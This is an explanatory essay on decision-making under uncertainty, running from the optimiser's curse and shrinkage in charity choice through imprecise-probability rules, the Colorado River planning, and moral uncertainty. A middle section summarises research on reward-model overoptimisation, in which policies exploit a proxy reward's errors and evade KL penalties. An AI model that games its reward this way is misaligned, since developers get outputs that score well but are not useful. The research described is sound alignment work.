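When all the options share a prior and have equally noisy estimates, the correction lowers every score without changing their order. A donor learns to expect less from the top charity but should still give to it. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others.

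*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, shows this with a simulation of 30 charitable programmes. The true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half the programmes were well studied, with an error of 50, and half were speculative, with an error of 200, but neither kind was better on average. In 10,000 runs, the programme with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest raw estimate.

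The correction gives the well-studied programmes an α of 0.8 and the speculative ones an α of 0.2, so a speculative programme needs four times the raw score to tie. A donor who used the corrected scores picked a well-studied programme about 90 per cent of the time and did better than with either of the simpler rules. If the true effects of the speculative programmes had also been four times as spread out, α would have been 0.8 for both kinds, so this result isn't a general argument against speculative projects.

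The correction can also change the boat's route. Suppose that blockage rates on the service's other channels average 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The log of 100 trips gives an estimate of b of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03, so α is 0.0016 ÷ (0.0016 + 0.0009), or 0.64. The corrected b is 0.64 × 0.10 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 0.122. This lowers the fast channel's score from 3.45 to 3.12, which is still above the slow route's 2.865. If the log covers only 20 trips, two of them blocked, the raw estimate of b is still 0.10, but the standard error is 0.067 and α is 0.26. The corrected b is then about 0.144 and the fast channel scores 2.76, so the boat should take the slow route.

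### Where the prior comes from

The designers have to decide which other channels to count. If they compare this channel only with other sandy ones, and those average 0.13, the corrected b from the short log is about 0.122 and the fast channel again ranks first.

Misjudging the size of the errors is just as damaging. Suppose the chooser with 100 options believes the standard deviation of the errors is 1 when it is 2. The winner's estimate then averages 5.6 above the mean. She halves this to 2.8, but the winner's true value averages only 1.1 above the mean.

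Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued against multiplying several rough guesses together and giving to whichever charity gets the highest product. His simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. The site gave no formal reason for choosing ten extra reviews over one or a hundred. The average beer rating can at least be calculated, whereas nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities.

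Karnofsky also considered claims of extremely large benefits. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of X with an error that is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1 and only about 0.01 when X is 100, so a more extravagant claim deserves less weight. This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error stayed at 1, the corrected value would be X ÷ 2, and extreme stakes would still dominate the decision.

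He did not expect donors to calculate such corrections, because he thought a formula would leave out too much of what people know. He preferred to state his prior openly as an intuition. Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, objected in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that this is just ordinary critical thinking and not a Bayesian method. Smith accepts the correction for organisations with long records of both their estimates and the measured results. Most charitable programmes lack such records, and he argues that an invented prior makes a hunch look like a well-founded probability. He recommends checking whether an option looks good under several different models, and funding projects whose results people can observe.

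Smith is right about the missing data, which is a good reason to distrust any exact correction. But it is a weaker reason to skip correcting, because a donor who uses the raw estimates is acting as if α were 1, the one value we can rule out when an estimate is noisy.

GiveWell corrects the inputs to its models instead of the final scores. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on adult income by 0.13, because the estimate comes from follow-ups to one trial and looks implausibly large. Noah Haber had proposed ranking programmes by the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertainty twice, since its inputs already include sceptical adjustments.

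*The best cause will disappoint you* doubts this defence because GiveWell adjusts each programme separately and ignores its own selection of the top few. If the adjusted figures were the average true values given all the evidence, selection would do no further harm, because Bayes' rule would already have allowed for it. But they may not be, and GiveWell concedes that it usually cannot check, because it doesn't observe the true values.

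Reviews of past grants offer a partial check. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a $17 million grant for childhood vaccination in Nigeria that staff had expected to avert about 4,000 deaths. They now think it averted about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as predicted. The review also describes a water chlorination programme that reached only about a third of the expected users. The curse predicts disappointment on average, so one better-than-expected result does not count against it, and two grants are too few to estimate a bias. But these cases suggest that errors by a factor of two or three are common enough to matter.

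Large online platforms are better placed, because they can estimate a prior from their past experiments. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta warned in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. Their method gives each experiment its own amount of shrinkage to limit the damage from a bad prior. In a fuller version with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report less bias than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when some of the assumptions were badly wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict how well the winner will do may need a different correction from someone who wants to avoid picking the wrong winner.

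### Errors in moral weights

The weight of 20 on killing the passenger is also an estimate, if the people who chose it could be mistaken. According to *The best cause will disappoint you*, the curse arises whenever we rank options using estimates with enough error to cause overestimates, even if the error doesn't come from noisy data. For example, a donor who compares projects that help chickens, shrimps and people has to multiply the suffering each project prevents by a moral weight for the species. The project that ranks first will tend to be one whose species she has weighted too heavily.

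A mistaken weight can affect one option much more than another. If the passenger's death should count as 30 instead of 20 on the second view, the fast channel's combined score is too high by 0.5 and the slow route's by only 0.05.

A moral weight is also harder to shrink than a probability. A rescue service can count blocked channels, but nobody can observe how bad a killing really is, so we can't measure how far past moral estimates were from the truth. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth could still apply the correction by aiming at the weight she would accept after long reflection, but that weight is no easier to observe.

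### Optimising a stand-in

People often maximise something that merely tends to accompany what they want, such as exam results as a stand-in for learning. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four kinds of failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and a rescue service that judges its boats by how many people they bring aboard could meet all of them:

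- Regressional failure is the optimiser's curse again. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so the boat with the most people aboard is partly the luckiest.
- In extremal failure, the measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. Faster boats bring more people aboard until one is so fast that its wake swamps the swimmers.
- Causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that has no effect on the goal. Boats that receive more distress calls bring more people aboard, because rough seas cause both, but generating extra calls would save nobody.
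- Adversarial failure comes from other people exploiting the measure. Crews paid for each person aboard might collect bathers who were in no danger.

Shrinkage corrects the regressional kind. It can't correct for a wake that is missing from the model.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a robot that maximises a measure covering only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Because the attributes compete for limited resources, the robot can always raise its score by taking resources from the omitted ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which endlessly optimising any such incomplete measure drives the person's welfare arbitrarily low.

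Suppose a boat has ten units of effort to divide between reaching swimmers (x) and protecting its passenger (y). The true value is √x + √y, but the measure counts only x. If x starts at 1 and y at 9, the true value is 4. Moving effort towards the swimmers raises the true value to 4.47 when x and y are both 5, then lowers it to 3.16 when x is 10 and y is 0. The measure keeps rising throughout, although it would be best to stop at x = 5. This is the reasoning behind quantilizers and other limits on optimisation.

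The result depends on competition between the attributes. An omitted attribute may go unharmed if the robot gives up nothing by preserving it and gains nothing by destroying it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the person can do better by revising the measure as the robot works.

### Errors with heavy tails

The true value to expect from a high-scoring option also depends on how often very large errors occur. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same distribution, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average and one that scores 100 is worth 50. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an option that scores 10 is worth only about 0.4 on average, and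 one that scores 100 about 0.04. A true value near 100 is practically impossible, so an option that scores 100 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error in its score.

Cutting every score by the same proportion is the wrong way to correct for errors like these. The chooser should expect the most from an option with some moderate score, and less from one that scores higher.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modelled an option's score as its true value plus an independent error and considered only options that score above a threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, the average true value of those options falls back to that of all options as the threshold rises, so extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have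 no upper limit, the average true value keeps growing instead.

They were mainly concerned with training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model, or "policy", to earn high predicted reward. To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers usually penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and current policies give to each output.

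Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. Because these outputs are so rare, the policy's divergence from the original model stays close to zero while its average reward grows without limit, and the policy can still be no more useful than the original.

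Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with seven billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 outputs from a chat model looked roughly normal. So did the smaller model's rewards for random text, though the larger model's were ambiguous. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, they found only modest rewards, on outputs so improbable that the divergence needed to produce them would have far outweighed the reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed rewards are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. The theorem that light-tailed errors lead to good results also assumes that error and true value are independent, which they think is probably false in practice.

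### Measuring the damage in reward models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of every output would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell while the proxy's score kept rising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, with smaller gains each time.

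More data makes a proxy safer to optimise, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Their proxies, based on the open model Qwen3, had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to pick the best of N, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any N.

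That peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. A formula in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. Growth is slow for the same reason that the step from 2.5 to 3.9 in the optimiser's curse is small. Aouad and colleagues compare the task to choosing the largest of many normally distributed values using noisy comparisons.

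They also derive a rule for how far to optimise, in which the divergence developers allow grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. A tighter limit forgoes some of the optimisation the data could support, and a looser one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models as judges. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts. Some of these judges answered at once and others reasoned first. In each run, a policy wrote pairs of stories, and training pushed it towards the one its judge preferred. The gold judge compared snapshots of the policy, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

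The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons the quick judges trained policies with a higher peak rating. One reasoning judge trained better policies midway through its own training, when it was 79.2 per cent accurate, than later, when it was 82.3 per cent accurate. A judge's accuracy on existing stories is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will remain once a policy starts optimising against it.

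Policies lost an average of 60 rating points between their peak and final snapshot with quick judges, and 130 with reasoning judges. In one run with a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the rating fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 reached at the same step with a judge that had received no special training. Larger policies trained by this judge tended to peak earlier. The eight-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of about 460, while the two smallest peaked near the end.

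The optimiser's curse in the ratings probably explains some of the average loss. Each run had about 47 rated snapshots, and the highest of that many noisy ratings is likely to be too high, so the next rating will usually be lower even if the policy has not changed. A fall of 300 points seems too large to explain this way.

More optimisation sometimes helped. In runs with a quick judge, Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest.

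The gold judge is also a stand-in for human readers. In one group of highly rated stories by a policy trained with a quick judge, 94 per cent began with the same line, which human readers would presumably have tired of. A different judge preferred the quick judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Developers who use a second judge to decide when to stop training therefore have to consider that judge's errors too, and each further snapshot they compare makes it more likely that those errors will determine which one they choose.

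## Choosing with a range of probabilities

Shrinking an estimate requires a prior, and sometimes nobody can defend one. The designers of the rescue boat must then choose using all the probabilities that their evidence allows. Suppose a severe storm has moved the sandbanks on both routes. The designers can say only that b, the probability of a blocked channel, is between 0.05 and 0.60, and that q, the probability of an accident on the slow route, is between 0 and 0.20. Any of these values of b can be combined with any of these values of q.

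With equal credence in the two moral views, the fast channel is still worth 5 − 15.5b, the slow route 3 − 13.5q, and waiting 0. Each option now has a range of expected values:

| Option | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −4.30 (b = 0.60) | 4.225 (b = 0.05) |
| Slow | 0.30 (q = 0.20) | 3.00 (q = 0) |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The fast channel is best if b is 0.05 and the slow route if b is 0.60, so the designers need a further rule.

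### Judging options by their worst case

Maximin ranks each option by its lowest expected value across the set:

value of A = the minimum of EV(A) over all probabilities in the set

The slow route is best under maximin because its lowest expected value is 0.30, compared with 0 for waiting and −4.30 for the fast channel. An older form of the rule uses outcomes instead of expected values. Under that form, the boat would wait even if the chance of an accident were one in a billion, because the worst outcome on either route is the passenger's death.

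A puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows the appeal of the newer form. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. They would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because it would have to be below one third for the first and above one third for the second. Maximin fits both, because the lowest possible chance of winning is one third for red against zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" against one third for "red or yellow".

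Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its standard foundation in 1989. One of their conditions is that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's case, a person could toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. Her chance of winning would then be exactly one third, whatever the mix in the urn.

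Now suppose one of the designers argues that q could be as high as 0.25. The slow route's lowest value falls to 3 − 13.5 × 0.25 = −0.375, so under maximin the boat waits. The choice changes once the upper limit on q passes 0.222, so a slightly wider range is enough to keep the boat from acting. Nobody has shown that the slow route is that dangerous, and it would still be worth 2.865 if q were 0.01.

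A peculiarity of the rule favours waiting. The value of waiting does not depend on b or q, so its worst case is the same as its best. But that value is certain only because a boat that waits is certain to save nobody.

### Giving some weight to better cases

Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. It takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest values, with a weight h between 0 and 1 on the lowest:

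value of A = h × lowest EV(A) + (1 − h) × highest EV(A)

If h is 1, this is maximin. With q allowed to reach 0.25, the fast channel is worth 4.225 − 8.525h and the slow route 3 − 3.375h. The fast channel comes first if h is below about 0.24, the slow route if h is between 0.24 and about 0.89, and waiting if h is higher. The rule therefore ranks waiting first only if the designer is very pessimistic. But h describes the designer's attitude to uncertainty, so more soundings of the channel would not reveal the right value.

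The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Jobst imagines one strategy that is worth 1 in every scenario and another whose value runs from 0 to 2. If h is above one half, Hurwicz's rule picks the first, even if the second is better in all but one of thousands of scenarios. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) makes the same objection with two tax policies that do about equally well if markets work as textbooks describe, and equally badly if markets fail severely. One also does well under moderate failures, which seems a good reason to prefer it, but neither Hurwicz's rule nor maximin takes this into account.

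Another approach is to weight a best estimate by the chooser's confidence in it, c. The value of an option is c times its expected value on the best estimate, plus (1 − c) times its lowest expected value. Suppose the designers' best estimates are still b = 0.10 and q = 0.01, but q could be as high as 0.25. The boat should take the fast channel if c is above about 0.87, take the slow route if c is between 0.12 and 0.87, and wait if c is below 0.12.

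Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin used reliability to narrow the set instead. They describe someone deciding whether to bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first are evenly matched, knows nothing about those in the second, and knows that one player in the third is much better but not which one. She might put each player's chance of winning at one half in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would have her discard the probabilities below a chosen level of reliability and apply maximin to the rest. Only probabilities near one half would remain for the first match, while a probability near zero would remain for the others. The boat's designers could use this method to drop q = 0.25 if the case for it were weak, but they would have to defend the cut-off, and the choice of route could depend on it.

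### Minimising regret

Leonard Savage's rule compares each option with what the chooser could have had. The regret of an option, under one assignment of probabilities, is the best available expected value minus the option's own:

regret of A = highest EV of any option − EV(A)

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The fast channel does worst on this measure when b is 0.60 and q is 0, because the boat could have had 3 and gets −4.30. The slow route does worst when b is 0.05 and q is as high as possible. The largest regrets are:

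| Option | q up to 0.20 | q up to 0.25 | q up to 0.25, fast channel closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 7.30 | 7.30 | not available |
| Slow | 3.93 | 4.60 | 0.38 |
| Wait | 4.23 | 4.23 | 3.00 |

The rule gives the same choices as maximin in the first two columns. It picks the slow route if q is at most 0.20 and waiting if q may reach 0.25.

The last column is odd because, under minimax regret, the boat takes the slow route if the harbour master closes the fast channel but waits if he opens it again. The boat never uses the fast channel, but having it available makes the slow route look worse, because the boat might have saved all five people by taking the fast channel. This violates a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contraction consistency, which requires that an option permissible in a larger menu stay permissible when other options are removed. Maximin satisfies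 this condition because its score for each option doesn't depend on the others.

Defenders of regret value it because it compares each choice with the alternatives. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND argued that it suits decision-makers who want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect. Investigators reviewing the rescue would certainly ask about the fast channel. But being able to justify the choice of channel does not help swimmers the boat failed to save, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, no choice would carry any regret, but it would still be a catastrophe.

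Jobst prefers Savage's rule to Hurwicz's because it uses information about every scenario. Savage's rule calculates a regret for each scenario, but then compares strategies only by their largest regret. In Jobst's example, the largest regret is 1 for both strategies, so the rule ranks them equally, no matter how many scenarios favour the second.

### Permitting more than one option

Some philosophers think that the evidence in such cases does not single out one choice, so a decision rule should not either. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one assignment of probabilities in the set. If q is at most 0.20, the rule permits both routes but not waiting, because the slow route is always worth at least 0.30. If q can be as high as 0.25, it permits all three, because both routes are worth less than zero when b is above 0.323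 and q is above 0.222.

Widening the range is less drastic here than under maximin, because it adds waiting to the list of permitted options without forbidding a rescue. But the rule then no longer excludes anything. A machine still has to do something, so its designers need a way to choose from the list.

The maximality rule, which Mogensen applied to charities, is more permissive than E-admissibility because it rejects an option only if a single rival beats it under every assignment. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one assignment and 0 under another, option B is worth 4 under both, and option C is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Maximality permits B because neither A nor C beats it under both assignments, while E-admissibility forbids it because A beats it under the first and C beats it under the second. Maximin would choose B, so people who want a safe compromise have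 a reason to reject E-admissibility.

A third rule rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. It can permit plainly inferior choices, such as the slow route in the rough-water case, where the fast channel always scored higher but the two ranges overlapped. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares all these rules on one numerical example. It also proves that every option that is best under some assignment passes the maximality test, and that every option that passes that test is permitted by the third rule.

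Mogensen and Thorstad object that permissive rules give each assignment of probabilities too much power. They compare the set to a committee on which one member can keep a policy available even if all the others consider it terrible. Requiring unanimity would be no better, because a rule that permitted only options that are best under every assignment would rule out every option in the boat case, including waiting.

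Levi narrowed the E-admissible options in two further steps. The chooser first selects those that do most to keep other admissible options open, then picks the one with the best worst outcome. If the boat's choice is final, the first step makes no difference. If the range for q extends up to 0.25, the second step selects waiting. If it extends only to 0.20, waiting is not E-admissible, and the two routes tie because the passenger may die on either. Levi's procedure is therefore as sensitive to the edge of the range as maximin is.

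### Refusing free information

New evidence can make a set of probabilities wider. Suppose that, based on good records of the currents, the swimmers are equally likely to have drifted into the north bay or the south bay. The boat can reach only the north bay. Searching there is worth 3 if the swimmers are there and −1 if they are not, so the search has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the boat should go.

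Then a witness offers to radio in a report. The designers know nothing about the witness, so the probability r that the report is correct could be anything from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the usual method for learning from evidence, which is to update every member of the set separately. If the witness says "north", the probability that the swimmers are there becomes:

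0.5r ÷ (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r

If the witness says "south", the probability becomes 1 − r. Either way, it widens from exactly one half to the full range from 0 to 1, which philosophers call dilation. The lowest expected value of searching is now −1, so under maximin the boat stays at the dock whatever the witness says.

Designers who foresee this would do better, by their own rule, to switch the radio off, and they should give up anything worth less than 1 to do so. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, call the conflict puzzling because both sides are compelling. It seems irrational to give something up to avoid free evidence before a decision, but it also seems that rational people can have imprecise beliefs.

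The radio still leads to a worse plan if the designers know that the witness is right at least half the time, so the example doesn't depend on the range for r including a witness who is always wrong. The boat then searches after "north" and stays after "south". Judged in advance, that plan has a lowest expected value of 0.5, compared with the 1 it could have had without the radio.

One reply is that the chooser should settle on a plan beforehand and keep to it. The plan "Search the north bay whatever the witness says" is worth 1 for every value of r, so the report does no harm. Engineers can build such a commitment into a machine, but when the machine acts on it, it will do something that maximin, applied afresh, forbids. Another reply is to adopt a permissive rule that allows both searching and staying after either report. The chooser would then never have to avoid the evidence, though she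 would be allowed to. In his thesis, Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the problem of dilation, but concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

Maximin can also go wrong when a chooser makes decisions one at a time. Suppose the swimmers are near either the east buoy or the west buoy, and the probability of east is between 0.2 and 0.8. Dropping a raft at a buoy is worth 3 if the swimmers are near it and −2 if they are not, because someone else may need the raft. Each drop has a lowest expected value of −1, so a boat that scores them separately drops neither raft. Dropping both is worth 1 for certain. Looking ahead and scoring the two drops together solves the problem here, but in the witness case, looking ahead only gives the boat a reason to switch the radio off.

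### Doing well enough in most scenarios

Planners who face deep uncertainty often use a rule that pays less attention to extremes. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call it "robust satisficing". The chooser first decides what would be good enough, and then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances:

value of A = share of the set for which A meets the threshold

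Suppose the designers would be satisfied with an expected value of at least 1, and give equal weight to equal stretches of each range. The fast channel meets this threshold if b is at most 0.258, which covers about 38 per cent of its range. The slow route meets it if q is at most 0.148, which covers 74 per cent of its range if the upper limit is 0.20 and 59 per cent if it is 0.25. Waiting never meets it. The boat therefore takes the slow route in both cases, though its lead is smaller with the higher limit.

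The ranking, however, depends heavily on the threshold. If q may reach 0.25 and the designers require an expected value of at least 0, waiting always passes, so it ranks first. If they require at least 3.5, only the fast channel can pass, so it ranks first even though it passes in less than a tenth of its range.

RAND developed a method of this kind, Robust Decision Making, around the turn of the century. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early application by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, who asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-saving technology. Robalino and Lempert built a model of many different energy users and selected 1,611 combinations of plausible values for its parameters. They then varied the five parameters that mattered most and measured the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a combined policy in each scenario. The combined policy could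 do better than a tax alone if users differed in their preferences and either the technology became cheaper at scale or people learned about it by adopting it. The method ends with a search for scenarios that would overturn the conclusion. Planners can also add new options along the way. In an example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, a city planning a flood defence might use its first results to come up with a layout for the wall that nobody had considered.

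Mogensen and Thorstad argue by analogy with voting that planners should count the scenarios in which an option is good enough, rather than those in which it is best. Suppose a combined policy is best in 60 per cent of the scenarios and a tax is best in the other 40 per cent. If planners split the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may be best in only 30 per cent, and the tax wins. Counting the scenarios in which each option is good enough, like letting voters approve more than one candidate, avoids this because when one version is good enough, the other usually is too.

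The argument works only if the threshold is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" as low regret, which is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can still change which of the others wins. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold. They also concede that a voting method without a threshold might be better.

A deeper worry is that counting scenarios brings back the single probability that planners said they could not defend. If the designers treat every value of b from 0.05 to 0.60 as equally likely, they act as if b were 0.325, the average. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the set may itself be the right response to poor evidence, rather than a list of candidates for one true probability, in which case the size of a part of it is not a probability. But they doubt this helps much, because writers on the method often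 call the probabilities unknown, which implies that true ones exist. The reply is weaker still when planners count possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

The method's record also can't yet support it, because policies meant to last for decades have not had time to succeed or fail. Lempert and his colleagues agree that empirical tests are needed to show whether the method leads to better decisions.

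### Planning for the Colorado River

The United States government recently used this approach to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. A drought that began in 2000 has drained much of the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, and the rules for operating them expired in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why its planners did not simply estimate the risk of a shortage. Researchers expect the river to become drier but do not agree on how to assign probabilities to its future flow, and the estimated risk can change greatly with the flow sequences used in the model.

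The planners instead tested each proposal in 400 sequences of river flow, including some drier than any on record. They ran each sequence from three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 simulations per proposal. They then measured the percentage of simulations in which a proposal met a stated goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in elevation every month. Below 3,490 feet, the dam can no longer generate electricity, and its remaining outlets may not be reliable enough to supply users downstream.

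The final study, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), gives these results for 2027 to 2039. The goal for Lake Mead was to keep the water level above 975 feet. The last column shows the largest planned cut in a year's deliveries, in millions of acre-feet, including assumed cuts for Mexico. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. Arizona, California and Nevada normally receive a total of 7.5 million acre-feet a year.

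| Proposal | Lake Powell goal met | Lake Mead goal met | Largest planned cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 35% | 69% | 2.1 |
| Supply Driven, cuts shared in proportion | 35% | 81% | 2.1 |
| Preferred Alternative | 58% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 4.0 |

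The government chose the Preferred Alternative on the ground that it balanced protecting the reservoirs against the harm of cutting deliveries. Another proposal met the Lake Powell goal more often. The Preferred Alternative's largest possible cut is bigger than Enhanced Coordination's, but the planners found that its average cuts would be smaller. The simulations showed what would be lost under each proposal, and officials decided how much of one goal to give up for another. Lempert and his colleagues had similarly described the method as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider.

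The figure of 58 per cent is a share of the simulated futures, and a sample with more dry sequences would have produced a lower share. The planners therefore used such figures to compare proposals, not as forecasts. They also worked out how dry the river would have to be for each proposal to fail, which depends much less on the mix of sequences. Under the Preferred Alternative, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once by 2036 if the river's natural flow averaged 10.1 million acre-feet a year or less over the decade. For Maximum Operational Flexibility, the threshold was 8.1 million. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, and early estimates put 2017 to 2026 at about 11.5 million.

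The limits of the range were controversial here too. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that some experts and water managers thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity and its cuts were too small in some scenarios.

In August 2026 the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) adopted the Preferred Alternative as a ten-year framework. The framework sets upper limits on the cuts but leaves their size to operating guidelines, which the department expects to issue for two years at a time. Officials can therefore respond to the flow they observe, instead of relying on one choice made in 2026 to suit every future in the set.

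## Weighing moral theories that disagree

Moral disagreement can remain after every factual question is settled. Even with better forecasts of the Colorado's flow, officials would still have had to decide how large a cut in deliveries was fair for the sake of a fuller reservoir. The rescue boat's designers would likewise still have to choose a route. Suppose a good survey has confirmed that b, the probability of a blocked channel, is 0.10, and that q, the probability of an accident on the slow route, is 0.01. If every life counts equally, the fast channel is better by 4.40 to 2.96. If killing the passenger counts 20 times as much as failing to save a swimmer, the slow route is better by 2.77 to 2.50.

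### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers think the designers' moral doubts don't affect what the boat ought to do. They think that if the equal-weight view is true, the boat should take the fast channel, however unsure its designers are about ethics. On this account, only doubts about the facts matter, such as whether sand has blocked the channel.

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, defends this position with two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure holds sweetener, but that might hold arsenic. Martha would like a steak and, after a lot of reading, is fairly sure that eating meat is permissible. Carla could safely bake the cake without using the bottle, and Martha could safely have tofu. Weatherson agrees that Carla would do something seriously wrong by using the bottle, but he thinks Martha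 may eat the steak, assuming she is right about meat. Carla should hold back because she cares whether people die, whereas Martha would have to hold back because she cares about avoiding wrongdoing as such, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this second motive unattractive and calls it "moral fetishism", a term he takes from Michael Smith.

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues that people's moral beliefs don't determine what they ought to do. If they did, someone who was certain of a false moral view would do as she ought by acting on it, and nobody could blame her, which Harman thinks is plainly wrong. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Under a rule that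 weighs moral doubts, Bob should break his promise if the wrong would be grave enough. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

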